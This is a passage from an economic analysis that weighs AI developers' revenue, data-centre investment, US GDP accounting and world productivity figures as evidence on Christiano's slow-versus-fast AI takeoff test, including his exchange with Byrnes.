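A $70 billion run rate in September would mean revenue of nearly $6 billion that month, leaving little more than $4 billion of the quarter's revenue for July and August together. OpenAI had earned about $2.2 billion a month in the previous quarter, so its monthly revenue would have had to fall slightly for two months and then almost triple. At a $50 billion run rate, September revenue would be about $4.2 billion and the other two months would average $2.9 billion, which is a plausible increase. Augment points out that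 companies define run rates differently and that some base them on bookings, so the $70 billion figure may have included contracts that customers had signed but not yet paid for.

### What the totals count twice and what they miss

OpenAI and Anthropic measure revenue differently. Both sell partly through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic counts these sales in full, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, but OpenAI might report only $80 of revenue. Part of Anthropic's lead in reported revenue therefore comes from this difference in accounting.

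Adding the cloud companies' own AI revenue to the $131 billion would count many payments twice. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express. Much of that spending is revenue for its suppliers. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 for Claude and Anthropic spends $50 of it renting computers from a cloud company, Anthropic and the cloud company together report $150 of revenue from the law firm's $100.

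National accounts avoid the problem by counting value added, which is a firm's revenue minus what it buys from other firms. If Anthropic bought all of that computing from other firms, its value added in the half-year was at most $7.3 billion, or 45% of its revenue. GDP also includes its suppliers' value added, but counts it only once.

AI developers also sell to one another. Some pay for the outputs of a competitor's model and train their own systems on them, a practice called distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* describes distillation's contribution to Anthropic's revenue as an open question. Anthropic is trying to limit distillation, so some of this income may not last.

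Investments between the companies also make AI revenue harder to interpret. Google, Microsoft and five chipmakers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Several of them also do business with Anthropic, so their investment can become their own revenue when Anthropic spends it on chips and cloud services, though it doesn't count as revenue for Anthropic. Sales financed this way reflect what investors expect AI to earn, unlike Anthropic's own sales, which reflect what customers already pay.

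However, the $131 billion leaves out every other developer, including Google, Meta and the Chinese companies. Much of the AI that large companies use comes from their own models, so no sale takes place. When Christiano proposed the test, he warned that revenue depends on whether a transaction happens within one firm or between two. AI revenue rises if a bank pays OpenAI to write software, but not if Google uses its own model for the same work.

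Revenue also leaves out most of what users gain. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The other 1.1 billion or so pay nothing. OpenAI earns money from them through advertising, at an annual rate of $3 billion according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, or less than $3 each a year. Many of them presumably get more value than that from ChatGPT.

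Revenue can also understate growth in the amount of work AI does when prices fall. If a company halves its price and sells twice as much, its AI does twice the work but its revenue stays flat. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively this year. The simple model of takeoff concerns the amount of work, which may be growing faster than revenue.

Christiano thought that the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure than revenue. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were about $21 billion. Anthropic's were about $17.5 billion. Annualized, the two companies' combined costs were roughly $154 billion, compared with revenue of $108 billion. Using costs instead of revenue makes little difference to Christiano's test, which works in factors of ten.

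### What $131 billion does to the odds

Christiano used Bayes' rule to turn his indicator into a calculation. Under the rule, an observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses by a factor equal to its probability under one divided by its probability under the other.

On the slow view, AI revenue is practically certain to pass any level below tens of trillions of dollars before growth explodes. On the fast view, growth explodes when revenue is at some unknown level between $10 million and $10 trillion. Christiano spread the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so each of its six factors of ten gets one-sixth.

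Suppose revenue reaches $1 billion and growth has not exploded. That is two factors of ten above the bottom, so one-third of the outcomes on the fast view have failed to happen and two-thirds remain. The odds shift towards slow takeoff by 1 divided by 2/3, or a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion only a third of the outcomes remain, and the factor is 3. In general, if revenue is *R* dollars a year, the factor is

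6 / (13 − log₁₀ *R*).

At $131 billion, the likelihood ratio is 3.2 in favor of slow takeoff. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would now give slow takeoff a probability of about 76%. Someone as confident in fast takeoff as Yudkowsky would change their probability much less. If he gave 5% to slow takeoff and 80% to fast, as another participant in the 2021 discussion guessed, his odds against slow takeoff would fall from 16:1 to 5:1.

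The result depends on the upper limit of the range, and even more on the lower limit. Christiano accepted that, by his usual definition, revenue might have to reach about $100 trillion to settle the question, and he was willing to use that as the upper limit. For reasons explained below, the last column of the table starts the range at $60 billion, Byrnes's figure for the annual size of the language translation industry.

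| AI revenue a year | $10 million to $10 trillion | $10 million to $100 trillion | $60 billion to $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| $131 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| $10 trillion | fast view ruled out | 7 | fast view ruled out |

Most of the evidence is still to come, whichever of these assumptions is used. With Christiano's original range, the 131-fold rise in AI revenue from $1 billion roughly doubled the factor. A further rise of less than eightfold, to $1 trillion, would nearly double it again.

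Like growth figures, revenue figures could not raise the odds of fast takeoff, whatever their size, until the explosion itself happened. Christiano saw nothing wrong with this. He gave the example of Alice, who expects the world to end at a particular moment, and Bob, who expects it to end at a random time before then. The longer the world survives, the less likely Bob's view becomes. Christiano complained that people who expected fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, would not acknowledge this kind of evidence.

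### Whether fast takeoff predicts anything about revenue

Byrnes, who thought fast takeoff was probable, rejected the calculation. He believed that no early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual ability, existed yet. He did not count large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, as one. He expected fast takeoff once somebody found out how to build AGI, and he did not think this implied anything about the earnings of other software.

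He illustrated this with physics. The law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be a mistake to treat the law as predicting that every half-life from a tiny fraction of a second to the age of the universe is equally likely, and then to count the measured half-life against the law. Byrnes said that Christiano had made the same mistake with fast takeoff by assigning it a range that nobody who held the view had proposed.

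Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim about AI systems that aren't AGI. If those systems transform the world first, then takeoff was slow, and AGI is probably no longer the thing to worry about. Anyone who expects fast takeoff must therefore expect revenue from those systems to stop short of tens of trillions of dollars. Byrnes could put all his probability on it stopping between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and the odds of fast takeoff would then change only as revenue moved through that range. But Christiano asked what principle would rule out $10 trillion if $1 trillion was possible.

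Byrnes suggested that language models might become about as important as the internet or the car, and then level off. That would be an enormous effect by ordinary standards, but it would hardly change how people should prepare for AGI. He thought the internet's effect on the economy already exceeded $10 trillion, though Christiano doubted this. If Byrnes was right, AI revenue could reach Christiano's original upper limit without a takeoff.

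His other objection was about the lower end of the range. It should have been obvious long before ChatGPT, he argued, that AI short of AGI could earn at least $1 billion a year, because translation was a $60 billion industry and the free website Babel Fish had offered low-quality machine translation since the 1990s. Everyone's theory predicted that much revenue, so reaching it wasn't evidence for any particular theory. The controversial part of Christiano's theory was the prediction of $100 trillion.

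This objection is more serious than the one about tritium. If everybody should have expected AI to earn as much as the translation industry, the range starts at $60 billion, and today's revenue shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.2. Christiano replied that it had not been obvious to him in advance that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He considered revenue a reasonable indicator of how general and widespread automation had become. If revenue kept rising each year, he would become more sceptical of claims that these systems were fundamentally different from real intelligence.

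Byrnes thought language models were very good at recombining concepts that people had already invented, but poor at inventing new ones and building on them indefinitely. He expected the models to level off while they still mainly assisted skilled people rather than replacing them. Once developers widely understood how to make a system that could keep working things out without its reasoning going wrong, he thought it might be two years or less before such a system became radically superhuman. He acknowledged that he could be wrong about all of this.

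His position is consistent, and revenue of $131 billion does not refute it, because a technology that only assists skilled people could earn far more. In the same exchange he noted that the IT industry was already worth more than $1 trillion a year. But he did not say at what revenue he expected language models to level off. That makes his view harder to test, since each new record can look unsurprising afterwards.

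Christiano also used revenue and investment to judge whether current methods would transform the world at all. He thought rapid growth was almost certain if they would, and at most about 25% likely otherwise. He had raised his own probability from 25% to 50% that scaling up these methods would soon transform the world. The growth since then also supports that belief, but it is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because AI that transforms the world soon could do so slowly or abruptly.

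### The pace of growth

The level of AI revenue favours slow takeoff, if it favours either view, but its growth rate has pointed towards fast takeoff. In the simple model where AI output adds to human output, takeoff is slow only if AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold a year.

AI revenue has grown much faster than the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Their combined revenue rose from about $4.8 billion to $27 billion, a factor of 5.6. If AI output started at today's revenue and kept growing at that pace, while human output grew by 3% a year, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin in early 2030. Output would have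 risen by only about 43% over the previous four years, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though AI would be earning tens of trillions of dollars by then.

That pace depended on Anthropic, whose revenue grew twelvefold. OpenAI's growth was just below the boundary. In his comment on the forum post, Christiano guessed that AI revenue was then growing two- to fourfold a year, a range that includes the boundary. He expected growth to slow as revenue became larger.

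Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold growth over a year. Anthropic's run rate then rose 14% in October, while OpenAI's was no higher in November than in September. If OpenAI's was also flat in October, the combined run rate rose that month from about $121 billion to $131 billion, a pace of 2.6 times a year, which is below the boundary. This is weak evidence because it covers only one month and half of it comes from a rounded figure and unnamed sources.

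The following dates assume that the combined run rate was $131 billion at the end of November 2026 and grows steadily from there.

| Revenue multiplies each year by | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | late 2029 | early 2033 |
| 3 | autumn 2028 | late 2030 |
| 4 | spring 2028 | early 2030 |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so AI revenue is now about 0.1% of it, and $10 trillion would be nearly a tenth. Even in the slowest row of the table, AI revenue reaches $10 trillion within seven years. Few industries of this size, if any, have doubled every year for that long, so the table is more useful for showing what each view requires than for predicting dates.

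### Reasons to expect a slowdown

OpenAI's stall is the clearest warning that revenue doesn't rise automatically with each model release. Its run rate in November was nearly 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. People familiar with the company blamed the disappointing launch of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The problem is temporary if the next model is better, and some of the customers OpenAI failed to win may have gone to Anthropic.

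Anthropic may be running out of large companies to sign up. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to September. Anthropic can at most double the number of these customers in the Fortune 500, so most further growth there has to come from each customer spending more.

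Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A company may hardly notice raising its AI budget from $100,000 to $900,000, but two more years at that rate would take the budget to $73 million. At some point the spending has to replace other costs, such as wages, or bring in new sales.

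Computing power is another limit on growth. Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals that cost significantly more than its usual multi-year contracts, and named them as a main cause of its third-quarter operating loss. This suggests that its sales were limited by computing capacity rather than demand, in which case its growth depends on how quickly suppliers can build data centres. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, about half of it before the end of 2030. That half averages roughly $106 billion a year, somewhat more than its present revenue run rate. Anthropic is therefore counting on further growth, although revenue wouldn't need to come close to tripling every year to meet these commitments alone.

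Companies going public routinely warn investors that their growth rate could decline, and Anthropic did so in its prospectus. Stock analysts expect a slowdown, and on average they forecast revenue of $54.6 billion in 2026 and $126.9 billion in 2027, or 2.3 times as much, according to the German-language article *Anthropic Aktie*. The 13 analysts' forecasts for 2027 range from $105 billion to $153.9 billion.

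If the two companies' combined revenue multiplied by 2.3 every year, it would reach $10 trillion around the beginning of 2032. This pace is below the boundary, so takeoff would be slow in the simple model. A moderate slowdown therefore makes Christiano's order of events more likely but delays it. If growth fell below twofold a year and stayed there, the model would produce no one-year doubling. If revenue levelled off at a few hundred billion dollars, language models would have reached the kind of plateau that Byrnes expected, and the question of takeoff speed would still be open.

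## AI investment and its contribution to GDP

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres for AI, planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, more than five times the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The spending figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), which used the plans the companies had announced by the time of their first-quarter results.

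| Year | Combined capex of the four companies | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | roughly $250 billion | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 2026 (planned) | $725 billion | 2.2% | 0.6% |

In July, Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). The total for 2026 is therefore likely to exceed the figure in the table.

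Capex is only a rough measure of AI investment. The totals include Amazon's warehouses and the data centres that all four companies build outside the United States, and they leave out spending by other companies that build data centres.

Much of the money goes to Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Its data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the three months to 26 July, out of a total of $96.2 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). That pace would bring in $356 billion a year. Adding this to the capex figures would count many of the same chips twice, because Nvidia's revenue is largely its customers' capital spending.

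### How a data centre enters GDP

Statisticians usually calculate GDP from spending on final products. They add consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports because the other categories already include them. If an American company buys a foreign machine, the full price counts as investment, and subtracting imports removes the part made abroad.

Suppose a company in Virginia pays $100,000 for a server. Of this, $80,000 goes to the foreign manufacturers of the chips and other hardware, and $20,000 to American firms that deliver, install and test it.

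| Entry in the US accounts | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Investment | +$100,000 |
| Imports | −$80,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$20,000 |

The $80,000 import is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import, so it has no net effect. The purchase therefore raises GDP only by the value of the American work.

The two entries may fall in different quarters. If the hardware arrives in September but stays in a wholesaler's warehouse until October, imports and inventories both rise by $80,000 in the third quarter, and the increase in inventories counts as investment. In the fourth quarter, inventories fall by $80,000 and equipment investment rises by $100,000. GDP is correct in both quarters, but comparing only imports with equipment investment would show a large loss in the third quarter and a large gain in the fourth.

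The building itself counts as investment in structures, and most of that work has to be done on site. Software and research count as investment too. When an AI company pays its own staff to write software or do research, there is no sale, so statisticians value the result at what it cost to produce. The salary of an engineer who improves a model can therefore raise measured investment immediately, even if the model never earns money.

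Once the data centre opens, most of its sales are business expenses for its customers, so they don't add to GDP directly. GDP is also a gross measure, which means it doesn't subtract the value that equipment loses as it wears out. If the server lasts five years, that loss averages $20,000 a year.

Investment's contribution to GDP growth depends on how much investment changes from one year to the next. A company that buys one such server every year adds $20,000 to GDP each year, but this raises growth only in the first year. If the four companies kept their capex at $725 billion in 2027, it would contribute nothing to growth that year.

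Christiano's prediction is about world output, from which imports are not subtracted. What the United States imports from Taiwan or South Korea is part of those countries' output, so the server adds the full $100,000 to world output. The four companies' planned increase in capex from 2025 to 2026 is $315 billion, or about 0.3% of world output. If all of it paid for additional production, it would raise world growth by only about 0.3 percentage points for one year, while a four-year doubling requires a lasting rise of about 16 points.

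### US growth in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that compiles the national accounts. BEA published this figure on 25 November in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Its first estimate, published on 29 October in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), was 3.4%. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace, and 3.4% corresponds to growth of about 0.8% in the quarter itself.

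The table gives the latest figures for five quarters beside the first estimates, mostly from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a list of its recent releases.

| Quarter | First estimate | Latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

These rates compound to growth of about 2.4% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, a period when AI investment rose sharply. That is slightly below the average since 1947, which the economist James Hamilton put at 3.1% in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The strong third quarter doesn't yet amount to an acceleration, since growth was just as fast a year earlier and then almost stopped.

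BEA revised its estimates for four of these quarters by between half a percentage point and nearly a full point. Most estimates of AI's contribution are no larger than that, so a small early effect could easily be hard to distinguish from the revisions. However, 4.4% growth in gross domestic income, which adds up what people and companies earn instead of what they spend, supports the higher figure for the third quarter.

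Investment in AI was strong. Business investment excluding housing rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the first estimate of third-quarter GDP, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Investment in information processing equipment, which includes servers, rose at a rate of 37.4%, software at 9.6%, and research and development at 7.5%. Equipment of all kinds contributed 1.16 percentage points of the 3.4% growth, about a third.

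The economy had grown just as fast a year earlier, when equipment contributed only a quarter as much as in 2026. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, equipment contributed 0.29 percentage points to growth of 4.3%, and information processing equipment only 0.16, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GDP increased 4.3% in Q3* (2025).

Imports are a large part of the explanation. They fell slightly in the third quarter of 2025, which added 0.67 points to growth. In the third quarter of 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 19.7% after inflation, according to *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, a National Memo commentary on the first estimate. Imports are about a seventh of the size of GDP, so an increase that large subtracts roughly two and a half points from measured growth, but most or all of that is added back as investment, inventories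 or consumer spending.

BEA also reports a measure of private spending that includes imports. It adds consumer spending to private fixed investment, which includes housing but not inventories. This measure grew at 5.8% in the third quarter, well ahead of GDP.

### How much of the growth came from AI

The estimates range from a large positive contribution to a large negative one, mainly because they answer different questions.

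The most negative estimate comes from analysts at the firm Eyler, who calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US growth. The Russian newspaper Kommersant cited them in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* and concluded that AI investment was holding the American economy back. This is a mistake, because the same equipment is also counted in GDP as investment or inventories, which cancels out the subtraction for imports.

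Zahn similarly wrote in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated* that AI had probably lowered the first estimate of growth, because technology companies imported so many chips. Imports can lower measured GDP only if statisticians record them but miss the matching purchases. This may happen temporarily, because trade and investment data come from different surveys. In November, BEA revised both imports and investment upwards.

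In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), published on the blog Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn used BEA's second estimate to compare investment in computers and software with imports of computers, computer parts and semiconductors. Their contributions to third-quarter growth were about equal and opposite, so the net contribution was close to zero.

His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres, which is mostly domestic work. In an earlier Econbrowser post, *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn said that including construction would not change the overall picture up to the end of 2025, when the available data stopped. The comparison also leaves out inventories, which rose strongly in the third quarter, mainly in wholesale trade and manufacturing. Hamilton identified them as the big difference from the quarter before. If some of that stock was imported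 chips, Chinn's method subtracts them as imports without adding them back as inventories, and the true contribution was above zero. One reason for companies to stock up, Kommersant reports, was a 15% tariff, due to take effect on 4 December, on products made from polysilicon, some of which help to power data centres.

A comparison of equipment investment with equipment imports can also miss Nvidia's profits. Nvidia designs its chips in America, but other companies manufacture most of them abroad. If it pays a Taiwanese manufacturer $10,000 for chips and sells them to an American data centre for $40,000, the $30,000 difference is mostly American output, even if the chips enter the country inside a foreign-built server that customs officers record at its full price.

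Imports have grown enough to offset much of the investment. American imports of computers and their parts rose from an annual rate of $226 billion at the end of 2024 to $436 billion a year later, according to BEA's *Imports of goods* (2026). The $210 billion increase equals about 0.7% of US GDP. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and they include computers that have nothing to do with AI.

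An accounting exercise doesn't show what the economy would have done without the AI boom, because it leaves out the boom's effects on other spending. Workers who build data centres spend their wages, which creates more demand, but the extra demand may also push up interest rates and discourage other spending. Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, tried to include these effects in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, to simulate an economy without the data centres.

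In Furman's simulation, the buildout alone raised GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices made households richer and more willing to spend, and the two together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. The GDP figures are cumulative since the boom began, so the effect on growth in any one year was smaller. The simulation excludes any productivity gain from AI, which Furman thinks may have begun but calls small and debatable.

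The result is plausible given the capex figures. The four companies planned to spend about $475 billion more in 2026 than in 2024, which is about 1.5% of US GDP. A 0.3% increase in GDP is a fifth of that, the same proportion as in the imported server example. The match is partly coincidence, because the model includes higher interest rates and knock-on spending as well as imports.

Furman warns that this is only one model. The effect of share prices is especially uncertain, and one estimate suggests it may be larger than he found. Bigot and Espic, in a 2026 study for the Bank of France that Chinn cites, attributed about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising share prices. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so this would be worth around 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth. However, their estimate covers the whole stock market, not just the gains due to AI.

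| Source | Period | What it measures | Effect on US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABA Banking Journal | Q3 2025 | all equipment investment, imports not subtracted | +0.29 points of annualised growth |
| BEA, first estimate | Q3 2026 | all equipment investment, imports not subtracted | +1.16 points of annualised growth |
| Kommersant (Eyler) | Q3 2026 | AI-related imports only | −1.5 points of annualised growth |
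| Econbrowser (Chinn) | Q3 2026 | computer and software investment minus related imports | about zero |
| Kommersant (Oxford Economics) | forecast made in early 2026 | AI investment by American companies | +0.4 points of growth |
| Furman | whole boom so far | simulated effect of the buildout alone | GDP 0.3% higher |
| Furman | whole boom so far | buildout and higher share prices | GDP 0.6% higher |

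AI can therefore account for a third of American growth by one measure and almost none by another, because the first counts what companies bought and the second counts only what was produced in the United States. The larger figure is more relevant for Christiano's purposes, since the chips add to world output wherever they were made, but it is still only about one percentage point of growth in one country.

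### What the boom displaces

Even domestic construction raises output only if the workers and materials would otherwise have been idle. According to Furman, the boom began when the American economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above target. In such an economy, a new data centre may take workers and money away from other projects, which economists call crowding out.

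Real GDP excludes price increases, so when prices rise, as they have most clearly for chips, growth in capex overstates growth in investment. According to The National Memo, prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades until the AI boom, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. A company that spends 77% more on equipment that has become 13% more expensive gets only about 57% more equipment. Other buyers also have to pay the higher prices, and their spending on other types of equipment has barely grown in two years after inflation.

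Firms in various parts of the country also report a shortage of construction workers. Investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the beginning of 2025. AI can't be the only cause of this decline, because deportations have also reduced the supply of labour and the decline began when the data-centre boom was much smaller.

AI investment can also reduce investment in parts of the economy that don't need chips or data centres, by raising interest rates. If AI companies borrow heavily, or the Federal Reserve raises rates to contain the extra demand, mortgages become more expensive and people build fewer houses. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter and has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

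How much of this is due to AI is disputed. The National Memo describes a widely held view that AI spending caused most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates, but suggests the cause may instead be that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher for longer. The timing also doesn't fit well, because most of the rise in mortgage rates came in September and October, long after housing investment began to fall. The war with Iran has also pushed up inflation, which would have put upward pressure on interest rates anyway.

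Crowding out makes AI's contribution to growth smaller than even the import-adjusted figures. If a builder leaves a housing project to work on a data centre, AI investment rises by the value of the builder's work and housing investment falls by about the same amount. Total output is about the same, but the accounts show a positive contribution from AI. Crowding out also limits how much of the growth that Christiano predicted can come from investment, because an economy with few idle workers can't build much more of one thing without building less of another.

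### Whether investment counts as economic impact

World output includes investment, so a four-year doubling that came largely from building data centres would satisfy Christiano's definition as he wrote it. But he used output as an indicator of AI's wider effects on the world, and a half-built data centre doesn't have those effects yet. It shows what investors expect AI to do, and it counts towards GDP in the year it is built even if nobody ever uses it.

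Nor would a construction boom in anticipation of AI meet Yudkowsky's test, which was 10% growth caused by AI that had already spread widely.

Christiano allowed that the value people put on speculative AI investments could matter to the order of the doublings, if AI revenue was still at roughly today's level when AI transformed the world. National accounts don't include the value investors place on a company, so if Anthropic's shares gained $1 trillion tomorrow, GDP would not directly change. They do include Anthropic's research, valued at roughly what it costs.

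Whether a takeoff counts as slow could therefore depend on how AI research is valued. Suppose that shortly before a takeoff, AI companies spend $1 trillion a year on research, and investors correctly believe the results are worth $50 trillion. The research would make up about 1% of world output if valued at cost, which would look almost normal, but counting it at its expected value would raise output by nearly half. The same takeoff might then count as fast under the first method and slow under the second. Christiano's definition doesn't specify a method, but statistical agencies would value the research at cost.

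The disagreement about valuation hardly matters yet, because investment is far too small to produce a doubling of world output. To add ten percentage points to world growth in one year, investment would have to rise by more than $10 trillion, about 14 times the four companies' planned capex for 2026, without reducing any other production. Companies already have trouble finding builders and chips for a fraction of that. If AI raises world growth to 10%, it will almost certainly be doing a great deal of productive work, perhaps including the construction. The difficulty of distinguishing investors' bets on AI from its actual impact mostly affects the first percentage point or so of extra growth.

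A slow takeoff could begin with an investment boom alongside ordinary growth, as in Epoch AI's GATE model. But the figures would look the same if investors were wrong about AI. The boom is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, as long as GDP stays on trend.

The spending might even help to bring about a fast takeoff, if the hundreds of billions of dollars the largest companies now invest each year buy enough computing power to make AI overwhelmingly powerful. Nobody knows whether they do, but the boom is increasing computing power far faster than it is increasing output, the combination that would make a fast takeoff possible.

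A collapse in AI investment would be equally hard to interpret. Chinn thinks the direct effect on American GDP could be close to zero, because imports would fall along with investment, although lower share prices would slow consumer spending. In Furman's model, a collapse would roughly reverse the boom's effects, but faster. In either case, GDP might fall less than 1% below where it would otherwise have been, and the fall could come from a shortage of finance rather than a failure of the technology.

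## Productivity statistics and world growth

World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reported these figures from the IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*. Output would have to grow by 18.9% a year to double in four years.

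The figures for earlier years are less exact. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put growth in 2024 at 3.3%. A year later, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), the fund gave an average of 3.5% for 2024 and 2025, so its estimate for 2024 must have risen to about 3.5%. In the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the fund's chief economist, put growth in recent years at around 3.3%, which is a fair approximation for 2023.

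| Year | World growth | Time to double at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | around 3.3% | 21 years |
| 2024 | about 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 23 years |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.4% | 21 years |
| Four-year doubling | 18.9% | 4 years |

If the forecasts are right, world output will grow by about 14% over the four years from 2024 to 2027.

The war with Iran reduced world growth in 2026. The IMF estimated that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused a net loss of about 0.3 percentage points, according to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The increase in the largest technology companies' capex could have added at most about the same amount that year, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. Without the war, growth might have been 3.4%, which is still an ordinary rate.

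The AI boom has had a clearer effect on where growth happens. Only 32 economies now account for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in the IMF's April forecast. The fund raised its forecasts for several countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand, and lowered them for many energy importers that have no part in the boom. It said it "remains to be seen" whether demand for AI will eventually bring faster productivity growth.

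No large economy is close to doubling in four years. The IMF expects growth in 2026 of 2.3% in the United States, 1.1% in the euro area and 0.7% in Japan. China, the other leading developer of AI, is forecast to slow from 5% in 2025 to 4.5% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). India's forecast is 7%, but even at that rate output would take about ten years to double.

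### American productivity since 2019

If AI does a growing share of the economy's work, labour productivity should rise, because official statistics count only the hours that people work. The United States is a natural place to look for this rise because it has the largest AI companies and detailed quarterly figures.

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 5 November 2026). Output rose at a rate of 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%.

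The three preceding quarters were weaker, and BLS has since revised its estimates for all three. The table combines figures from the November release, the August release (BLS, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026) and earlier releases.

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
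| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | – |

In March 2026, BLS estimated that productivity had grown well above its long-run average in the last quarter of 2025. By August, it had revised that estimate to well below average. The 3.6% estimate of third-quarter productivity growth may also change, because BLS published it before BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the estimate of hours stays the same, the extra output would add about one percentage point to productivity growth.

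Annual figures are steadier. Nonfarm business productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). In the August figures for the whole business sector, which includes farming, productivity rose by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. Its growth slowed in 2025 even though AI companies' revenue was multiplying.

Whether productivity growth has revived since the pandemic depends on the years compared. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the period since 2022 with 2013 to 2019 in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco uses longer periods in *SF FedViews* (2026).

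| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 1947 | 2.1% | BLS |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | San Francisco Fed |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | San Francisco Fed |
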